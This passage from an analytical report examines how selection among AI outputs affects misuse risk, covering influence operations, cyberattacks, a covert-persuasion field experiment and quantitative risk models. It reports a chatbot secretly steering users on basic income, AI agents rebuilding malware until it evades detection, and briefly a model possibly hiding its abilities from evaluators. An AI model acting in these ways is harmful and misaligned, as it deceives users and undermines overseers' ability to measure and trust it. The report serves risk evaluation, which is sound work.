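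With so few conditions, the true correlation in the first study could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and noise in the estimates pulls the measured value towards zero. Still, picking messages by their effect on opinions may add little to a campaign's effect on action. Selection also had less room to increase action, because the eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts (16.2 to 23.7 points), whereas their effects on support for the petition differed more than tenfold.

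### Whether low variation limits the gain

When messages are about equally persuasive, picking the best one achieves little, and the average is a good enough guide to misuse risk. This is largely the case for replies from a commercial model to a single prompt, where selection at every turn added 0.63 points to effects of around 10 points, or about 6%. Ignoring selection in this case would cause a smaller error than testing GPT-5 with the wrong prompt.

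The objection is weaker for single messages. Their effects differ by a few points at most, but the average effects are also small. In every row of the table for 100 messages, a perfect selector would at least roughly double the average effect, and a selector with an accuracy of 0.3 would increase it by 30% to 50%.

Small gains can also add up over a large audience. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that test several advertisements and run the best. With a budget of $5 million, testing raised the votes won from 25,000 to about 40,000. The gain was smaller with $1 million, from 5,000 to about 6,600, because a smaller campaign can afford fewer advertisements and smaller tests.

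These simulations assume that differences between advertisements shrink outside the survey by the same proportion as their average effect. The researchers estimate that effects are about 100 times as large in surveys as in the field, so a gain of 0.3 points in a survey would mean about 30 extra votes per million viewers. Effects also fade over time. In the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

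In the simulations, producing an advertisement costs $15,000 and testing it costs $2.50 per participant. A language model can write another text message for practically nothing, so almost the whole cost of adding a candidate is testing it, which comes to $2,000 for 800 people. This makes it worthwhile to test more messages, but doesn't increase the variation among them.

Users can get more variety by changing the prompt, the model, the issue or the audience. These choices made a bigger difference than picking among replies, but averaging over conditions hides their effect. An evaluator can account for this by trying several prompts on each model, choosing the best with one group of participants and measuring its effect on another.

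## What observed misuse shows about selection and reach

In a survey experiment, researchers make sure that people read the persuasive text. Outside an experiment, somebody has to post it, a platform has to show it to people, and they have to stop and read it. Much of the public evidence on whether this happens comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned for misuse and what became of the output. Many of the cases are influence operations, which are campaigns to sway public opinion by people who hide their identity.

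### How much influence operations produce and how far it spreads

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. At least seven were in Category Three or lower. The table shows five of the nine, followed by two from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

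| Operation | Output | Audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little observable engagement | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | 2 |
| Automated fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Videos on several channels, no evidence of wider spread | 3 |
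| Political tweets in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | None found outside the network | 1 |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily content for one station | Radio listeners and readers of local news outlets | 4 |
| Campaign for an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Articles and comments | Typically single-digit engagement, but some articles on regional news sites | 4 |
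| Content farm linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Batches of short posts | Over 150,000 views for one tweet | 3 |

How much content an operation produced had little to do with how many people it reached. The French agency ran about 70 fake news sites and over 300 X accounts, yet most of its articles drew little response. The radio operation had an audience from the start because it supplied content to a working station. Anthropic found that operations reached the largest real audiences when state media distributed their content.

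Two operations that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 fit this pattern. Campaigns that placed false stories in established media seem to have reached more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Real outlets published nearly 100 articles that an Iranian group had pitched under fake journalists' names, as CNA reported in *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026).

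The Russian operation, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "Dark Clark", ran a fake research centre in Latin America. OpenAI placed it in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But much of the centre's published work was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians, as Antoniuk notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators did forge leaked documents with ChatGPT, so AI may have contributed to the operation's reach, but the quality of AI-written text can't explain most of that reach.

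The Breakout Scale also measures where content travels, not how many people see or believe it. The Argentine campaign rated higher than Rybar because a few news sites ran its articles, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether the campaigns change public opinion.

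### How much operators select

Several of these operators seem to have published nearly everything their model wrote. A user in the Rybar case generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The Kenyan operator asked for 50 tweets at a time and in several sessions had Claude add a button to copy them all. In Bangladesh, scripts generated the stories, turned them into videos and queued them on YouTube weeks or months ahead, which left little chance to learn from what viewers liked. For operators like these, an average over the model's outputs accurately describes what they post.

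Others did review their material. A group linked to an Iranian opposition movement had a committee approve content. In another of OpenAI's cases, a manager sent detailed feedback on articles for African news sites. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese team that planned to test topics, formats and audiences repeatedly on Facebook, though its campaign gained little real engagement.

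A model can do some of the selecting too. *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (Security Boulevard, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic case in which the operators of over 100 social media bots had Claude make tactical decisions about engagement. The operation reached tens of thousands of real accounts, though this doesn't mean it persuaded their owners.

Engagement figures can also be worthless for selecting posts. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard that tracked likes and views, and one user asked the platform to produce a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. Anyone who ranked posts by those figures would partly have been measuring their own bots' activity.

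Scammers have a better signal because they can count the money. One group in Cambodia had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed an estimated amount to extract from each victim. This helped them choose among victims more than among messages. (Their records suggested thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify.)

The clearest case of selecting outputs comes from hacking, where outputs are easy to check. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test whether security products detected its malware. When the products did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it escaped detection. The share of single versions that escape detection would badly understate what such a group can do.

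### Why wide reach is weak evidence of quality

Even when operators post everything, platforms and audiences select afterwards, and they can do so very unevenly. One Rybar tweet got over 150,000 views, about 2,600 times as many as another, which got 57. The first account had over 600,000 followers, about 725 times as many as the second, which had 827. If views rise in proportion to followers, wording, timing and luck together explain a factor of less than four. OpenAI also concluded that follower counts probably determined the result.

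Reach is usually heavy-tailed, meaning that a few items get a large share of all views. This happens when the factors that affect reach multiply. An account with ten times the followers, posting when twice the share of them is online, can be expected to get 20 times the views for the same text.

Threat reports seldom give views post by post, so an example has to assume the numbers. Suppose that a text one standard deviation more persuasive than average gets 1.5 times the views, while one standard deviation of everything else (followers, timing and luck) multiplies views by ten. If both effects are normal on a logarithmic scale and independent of each other, the top 1% of posts get about half of all views. The correlation between persuasive quality and the logarithm of views is

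ρ = ln 1.5/√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 10)²) ≈ 0.17

The most-viewed of 10,000 posts will typically have about 8,000 times as many views as the median post. But its text is on average only 0.67 standard deviations more persuasive than that of the average post, which is less than a perfect selector would gain by choosing the best of three drafts. The post's reach is mostly due to a large following and good luck, so it is not good evidence that AI writes irresistible propaganda.

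When harm adds up over views, the average should weight each post by its views. In this example, the weighted average is ln 1.5, or 0.41, standard deviations above the unweighted one. The amount of luck in how posts spread doesn't change this, because luck helps weak and strong texts equally. If posts' effects on opinion have a standard deviation of 2 points, an evaluation that weights all posts equally is too low by about 0.8 points. The error would be zero if people shared posts for reasons unrelated to persuasiveness, and the evaluation could be too high if they preferred funny but unpersuasive posts.

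Heavy tails also make a typical post a poor guide to total reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports low views for typical posts promoting a fake think tank, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. In the example, mean views per post are about 15 times the median, and the top 1% of posts get half of all views. A sample of 50 posts would include none of that top 1% about 60% of the time.

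In some operations, even the most viewed posts reach few people. Chinese operators ran a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views. None of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views. According to the operators' own report, platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, so moderation was selecting against the campaign.

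### Eight weeks of undisclosed persuasion

Reach also limits what a chatbot can do to its own users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a field experiment. They built a chatbot with the features of a commercial one and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for the next eight weeks:

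- The stealth group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

The stealth chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% range 0.000 to 0.069), while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. The stealth chatbot shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

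The chatbot had few chances to persuade users about basic income because the topic rarely came up. The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter it at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics for all groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, but such conversations were only about 3.4% of the total.

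Lack of exposure explains only a factor of two in the tenfold gap, since Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the argument was 0.068 standard deviations. The remaining factor of about five comes from a weaker effect on those exposed. The stealth chatbot's remarks on basic income had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot, and some of their effect may have faded before the final survey. More exposure didn't clearly increase the effect, either. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views didn't change more.

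The model and instructions could persuade people who were paying attention. Among participants paid to discuss social media with the chatbot, a similar instruction shifted views of social media by 0.17 standard deviations.

A gain from selection measured in a survey can therefore shrink greatly in use. Choosing among replies at every turn added about 0.63 points to commercial models' effects in the survey experiments. If that gain fell in the same proportion as the overall effect, only about 0.06 points would remain. Choosing the most persuasive replies could also drive users away from the chatbot. Users found even the restrained stealth version more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

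But a tenfold discount would be wrong for many kinds of misuse. The experiment tested a company using deliberately mild instructions to quietly steer its own chatbot on one issue, with users who knew they were in a study. A romance scammer whose target is already writing back has that person's attention, as in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also note that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election.

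### More attacks at similar quality

The main change in cyberattacks so far is the number of attempts. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and found that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent while lowering their costs (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

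Anthropic's hacking cases show the same pattern. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched software and phishing, and none needed a technique new to defenders. The volume was striking. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords and keys developers had left in the code. If only one app in 10,000 contained a usable key, that search would find 180. Another attacker extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

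A test of how often one attack succeeds would miss this kind of growth. Suppose attackers used to make 1,000 attempts, and 2% succeeded. Now attacks are cheap enough to try on less promising targets, so attackers make 10,000 attempts, and 1% succeed. The success rate has halved, but the number of breaches has risen from 20 to 100. Anthropic expects lower costs to lead attackers to pursue less promising targets in this way.

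More attempts can't raise the number of victims forever, because some organisations have no weakness that the tools can exploit. Martin summarises the NCSC's message as being that AI hasn't made standard security practices obsolete, but leaves organisations that neglect them less margin for error.

"Similar quality" holds only in comparison with skilled attackers. In Anthropic's cases, individuals ran campaigns that would once have needed a team, so weak attackers can now do much more. Even the comparison with skilled attackers may not hold for long. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expected AI mainly to increase speed, scale and efficiency, but on 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

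### What incident records leave out

Incident records have two opposite biases. Most failures go unrecorded because few people report a scam message they deleted or a fake that nobody shared, so misuse looks more successful than it is. But the most successful deceptions may never be identified, because nobody reports a fake that fools everyone. Tips also depend on someone being suspicious, and Anthropic found both the Central African operation and the Kenyan one through tips, the first from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries and the second from OpenAI.

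Suppose that out of 1,000 operations, 900 fail, 90 succeed with modest reach and 10 fool a large audience. If investigators find 5% of the failures, half of the modest successes and 10% of the big ones, their records will contain 45 failures, 45 modest successes and one big success. Modest successes then make up about half of the record but only 9% of all operations. The share of big successes looks about right, at 1.1% instead of 1%, but only because investigators happen to miss failures and big successes at similar rates. If they had missed that one big success too, it would look as if big successes never happen.

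AI companies' records have somewhat different gaps. The companies can see operations while people are still preparing them, so their records include some failures that would never have attracted attention. But Anthropic can't see what happens to an operation's content once it leaves Claude, and its bans stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. The company also chose its most notable and novel cases to publish. If it chose them for their success, typical operations would reach even fewer people, but an operation can also be notable for an unusual method.

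The published record is also small. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024. If one operation in 100 became a runaway success, a random sample of 40 would include no such operation about two-thirds of the time.

Some misuse never passes through a company that could record it. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the operators apparently went ahead without it. Their reports also mentioned running Chinese models on their own computers, where no developer can see the prompts.

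Records can lag behind events as well. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software vulnerabilities but had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements describe different things, but anyone relying on the first would have been slow to notice the rise in attacks.

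Investigators could find many of the missing failures by checking a random sample of posts or accounts, whether or not anyone had complained about them. This would help less with the missing successes, because a fake that fools its audience may also fool investigators.

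## Estimating risk for a whole population of users

Incident records miss so much misuse that anyone estimating how much harm a model's users will do in a year has to build the figure from its parts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., December 2025) describes a way to do this, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., December 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

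### Four factors and a simulation

The method multiplies four factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

If 200 groups each make 50 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, then 200 attacks will succeed each year and cause $20 million of damage.

Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for attackers who get no real benefit from AI, which gives the baseline risk. They then repeat the estimates for attackers with full access to an AI model of a stated ability. The difference is the marginal risk, which comes from uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

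An attack usually has several steps, such as getting into a network and copying the data out. It fails if any necessary step fails, so the probabilities of the steps multiply. If an attack has five necessary steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack has a 33% chance of succeeding.

Hard data on most of these numbers is scarce, so the method relies on expert estimates. For each number, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The researchers then fit a curve to the answers. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of actors, the curve's mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a and b are its two ends and m its peak. A curve that runs from 50 to 600 actors and peaks at 100 has a mean of 175, well above the most likely value.

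A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times (Monte Carlo simulation) gives a distribution for the total risk.

The width of that distribution reflects how unsure the experts are about averages, not how much attackers differ from one another. The 95th percentile is a pessimistic estimate of the average, so it does not measure the harm done by the most harmful 5% of attackers. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably understates the total when a factor has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling tails separately.

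### What the nine cyber models found

The nine scenarios range from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. With October 2025 AI, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of them, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. The estimated risk was even higher with a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks the researchers used. AI has improved so much since October 2025 that what attackers have today is probably closer to this hypothetical model than to the AI of that time.

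The factor that contributed most to the risk in one scenario could contribute little in another, or even lower the risk. Attempts per actor never contributed most. This is consistent with the surge in attacks in autumn 2026, because more actors can also cause a surge.

The two exceptions were state espionage and ransomware against large companies, where the estimated risk fell. One reason given was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But the estimates for attackers with AI also had narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which alone lowers the mean. In the example above, narrowing the range from 50–600 actors to 80–150 lowers the mean from 175 to 105, although the peak stays at 100.

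Those ranges came from a language model. Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the scenario both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

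The human experts made visible mistakes too. One estimated a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without looking at the baseline. Another gave the same answer no matter how capable the AI was assumed to be.

A laboratory trial provides a rare check on expert judgement about uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Half had AI models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

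| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, even though they knew the work best. The superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) came closest. In all three rows, forecast success was also well above what was forecast without AI. Only four people in one group and five in the other finished, so the trial can't rule out a benefit from AI. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

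### Where selection enters each factor

The number of actors depends on how well the method works. Murray and colleagues estimate the number of actors and the success rate separately, but acknowledge that more people would probably make attempts as success became more likely. If the success rate doubles and this draws in twice as many actors, successes rise fourfold, while a model with a fixed number of actors predicts only a doubling. The best method in circulation probably attracts the new actors, since that is the one they can copy.

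In the four-factor model, an attempt is an attack that somebody launches, but much of the selection happens beforehand, among drafts. A scammer who generates 200 messages and sends the best one to a single victim has made one attempt, and the extra drafts raise its probability of success. Multiplying 200 attempts by the success rate of an average message would get both factors wrong.

That probability is where selection can matter most. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI model's output works 30% of the time at each. Used once per step, the outputs succeed together 0.24% of the time. An attacker who can check each step and try it up to five times gets through a step with a probability of 83%, and through all five with a probability of 40%. An attacker who can check only the final result, and who runs the whole chain five times, succeeds 1.2% of the time. Both use at most 25 outputs.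 (The first attacker's advantage shrinks if a failed step alerts the victim.)

The cyber models leave out much of this gain. Experts estimated each factor for an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task more than nine times out of ten and would usually fail at harder ones. The researchers then placed real AI models on this scale using one attempt per task. A task that an AI model solves one time in ten is therefore treated as too hard for it, even though 22 independent attempts would solve it 90% of the time. Hackers can often tell when an attempt has worked, so success over many attempts is the better measure for them.

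Attackers choose their victims, so the relevant average for damage per success covers the targets they pick, who may be richer or less well defended than most. This average is also hard to estimate from a few past cases because it can depend mostly on rare, very costly attacks. For example, if 99% of successful attacks cost $100,000 and 1% cost $50 million, the mean is about $600,000, and the rare attacks account for over 80% of it.

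### Users who differ and users who fail together

Multiplying averages gives the right total only if the factors are unrelated across actors. Suppose 900 casual attackers make 10 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time, while 100 practised attackers make 100 attempts each and succeed 10% of the time. The average actor makes 19 attempts and the average success rate is 1.9%, so multiplying these by 1,000 actors gives 361 successes. The true total is 1,090, of which the practised attackers account for 1,000. Averaging the success rate over attempts (5.7%) instead of over people gives the correct total.

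Trials of AI assistance suggest that users differ a lot. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with or without a language model. The average result improved, but the gains were very uneven. Skill at eliciting, filtering and verifying the model's outputs predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained hardly anything or did worse. Filtering and verifying are forms of selection, so differences in selector accuracy probably explain part of the variation between users.

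Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, plot the average of the top half of performers next to the overall mean, which few such studies do. With AI, novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions rose from about 5% to over 17%. But AI models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. A user who had simply copied that model's answers would have nearly doubled the novices' average. (The researchers assigned only some of the participants at random, so the comparison with unassisted novices is weaker than in a full trial.)

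In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. Growing cells was the only task with enough successes to compare heavier and lighter users, and heavier users did no better at it, so the amount of use is a poor measure of skill.

Even a large trial can't directly show how the benefit varies from person to person, because each person is in only one group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. AI could have helped 13.5% of people and hurt nobody, or it could have helped as many as 44.7% and hurt 31.2%.

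A trial this small will probably miss the most capable users. A random sample of 77 people has about a 7% chance of including anyone from the top 1 in 1,000. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. They may therefore understate what people could do after months of practice or with better tools.

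Users can also share a weakness, which makes their outcomes correlated. Suppose each of 1,000 users has a 0.1% chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 63% of the time. Now suppose they all depend on the same method, which has a 10% chance of being sound. If it is sound, each user has a 1% chance of success, and otherwise nobody succeeds. Each user's overall chance is still 0.1%, and the expected number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success is now only about 10%, and when the method is sound, about ten users succeed on average.

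Two of Anthropic's system cards suggest that AI models can create this kind of dependence. Anthropic reports that when five teams planned catastrophic biological scenarios in a trial with Claude Mythos 5, all five chose the same main class of agent, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan. It also reports that testers of the later Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 without safeguards, found that the model kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. A thousand users of such a model may be making far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

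Evaluations can be a shared cause of error. If testers fail to draw out an AI model's full ability, or the model hides it, every risk estimate based on their scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that if a risk model included the probability of this happening, it would matter more than any other parameter.

### Five thousand actors and ten million views

A worked example shows how much these choices can change an estimate. Suppose 5,000 actors each generate 200 messages on one political issue, or a million in all. The messages' real effects on opinion are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 percentage points and a standard deviation of 1 point. The messages the actors post get ten million views in total, each by a different person.

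If the views go to average messages, 2% of the ten million people, or 200,000, change their minds. If each actor posts only the best-looking of their 200 messages, that rate rises by ρ × 2.75 percentage points, according to the gain formula for an imperfect selector. If all the views go to the best-looking message in the whole pool, it rises by ρ × 4.86 points instead. The table gives the number of people who change their minds.

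| Selector accuracy (ρ) | Views on each actor's best | Views on the best of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1 | 227,000 | 249,000 |
| 0.3 | 282,000 | 346,000 |
| 0.5 | 337,000 | 443,000 |
| 1 | 475,000 | 686,000 |

With ρ = 0.5, an evaluation that reports the average understates the harm by a factor of 1.7 or 2.2, depending on how views are distributed across messages. The higher figure is an extreme case that requires one message to get every view. If all 5,000 actors instead post their favourites, and each extra point of effect brings a post 1.5 times as many views, the total is about 369,000, much closer to the figure for each actor's best.

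Differences between actors can raise or lower these totals. If half the actors have a ρ of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, the total for each actor's best is still 337,000, but it rises to 420,000 if everyone copies the messages of the skilled half. If half of the variance in effects comes from the actors' prompts, an actor who sticks to one prompt chooses among messages whose effects vary less. The total then falls to 297,000, assuming that ρ is still 0.5 among messages from the same prompt.

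Some harms may require an exceptional message, for example one that moves opinion by more than 6 points. That is four standard deviations above the mean, so the million messages should include about 32 like it. A test of 1,000 messages would contain none about 97% of the time. With selectors that have a ρ of 0.5, the actors would post only about 8 of the 32.

The shape of the tail affects some of these results much more than others. All four distributions in the next table have a mean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1. The selector's scores have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with the effects after the effects are converted by rank to a normal scale, which keeps the selector equally good in each row.

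| Distribution of effects | Views on each actor's best | Views on the best of the pool | Messages above 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 320,000 | 362,000 | 0 |
| Normal | 337,000 | 443,000 | 32 |
| Exponential | 379,000 | 624,000 | 6,700 |
| Power law (α = 3) | 389,000 | about 1.1 million | 8,200 |

When each actor posts their own favourite, the four totals differ by only about a fifth. An evaluator who expects views to be spread over many actors therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the tail and should focus on estimating ρ. When one message gets all the views, the highest total is about three times the lowest.

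A test of 1,000 messages could settle whether the distribution of effects is exponential or normal if we knew each message's real effect. About seven messages should have effects above 6 points if the distribution is exponential, and probably none if it is normal. But if 800 people read each message, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. Even with normal effects, about 24 of the 1,000 messages would then measure above 6 points, nearly all of them by luck. Such a test would need 800,000 readers and cost $2 million at the $2.50 per participant that campaign researchers assumed.

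### Comparing best with best

People were picking the most effective propaganda and scams long before language models existed, so comparing the best AI outputs with average human ones would credit AI with gains that come from selection.

Suppose human writers produce messages with the same average quality and variation as the AI's, but each of the 5,000 actors has time for only five drafts. With ρ = 0.5, the actors' favourites would change 258,000 minds, and the best message of the whole pool would change about 404,000. The AI's contribution is then 79,000 if views go to the actors' favourites, and about 40,000 if they go to the best of the pool. Comparing the AI's best with the average human message would instead give 137,000 and 243,000, while comparing the two averages would give zero.

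In this example, AI only makes drafts cheaper. Its contribution is larger if it also makes the average draft more persuasive, as it did in the experiments where AI models persuaded better than expert humans, and larger still if it brings in people who would never have written propaganda. The contribution also depends on what the ten million views would otherwise have gone to. If AI messages displace harmless entertainment, all of their harm is added harm, but if they displace human propaganda, only the difference in harm is.

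Published comparisons often mix selected and unselected material. In the 2021 experiment with GPT-3, the human articles came from real propaganda campaigns, so they had passed whatever review the propagandists applied. Comparing them with unselected GPT-3 articles was therefore biased against GPT-3. Comparing them with the best of three GPT-3 articles may be biased in its favor, because the researchers chose the best articles using survey data that the propagandists may not have had.

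The baselines in the cyber models have a similar problem. Murray and colleagues note that attackers typically reveal information only about successful attacks, and that victims can report only the attacks they detect. If failed attacks are missing from the records, the baseline success rate will be too high and the estimated uplift from AI too low.

### A procedure for evaluators

Evaluators can estimate the effects of selection with methods that already exist, in roughly this order:

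1. State the kind of harm: additive, at-least-one or best-output. For additive harm, the evaluation should weight outputs by how many people each one reaches. For at-least-one harm, it should allow for shared causes of failure.

2. Choose n from plausible use. A company can count in its own logs how often people regenerate an answer, and outside testers can try a low, a middle and a high figure. Great precision is unnecessary when effects are roughly normal. In the worked example, doubling the drafts per actor from 200 to 400 adds only about 11,000 to the 337,000.

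3. Include a realistic selector. The testers can ask people who resemble the expected users to choose among drafts, then compare the average effect of their choices with that of randomly drawn outputs. This measures the gain from selection directly, and it is much cheaper than measuring every message. With 100 chosen and 100 random messages and 200 readers for each, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.5 points, against an expected gain of 1.4. That takes 40,000 readers, or $100,000 at the same price. A second run with a scoring model as the selector would show what automation adds.

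4. Report the spread and the upper quantiles. The testers should first subtract sampling error, then separate differences between outputs from differences between prompts and between users. When the data are too few for quantiles, they can publish every result. Anthropic did this for expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found its help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it a 0. The two high ratings matter more for misuse than the median does, because they show what some users can get out of the model.

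5. Test any winning output, prompt or strategy again on new participants, and use only the second result in the risk estimate.

6. Give a range, with the assumptions behind each end, and apply the same selection to the human baseline. METR also recommends registering predictions before a trial, because they give readers something to compare the result with.

In the worked example, an evaluator who didn't know whether ρ was 0.3 or 0.5, or how concentrated the views would be, would report between 282,000 and 443,000 changed minds. The figure for actors who post everything would still be 200,000. Compared with the human writers, who each have five drafts, AI's own contribution would be between 24,000 and 79,000. That contribution is largest when ρ is 0.5 and the views go to each actor's best message, and smallest when ρ is 0.3 and one message gets all the views. The assumptions that produce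 the highest total therefore differ from those that produce the largest contribution from AI.
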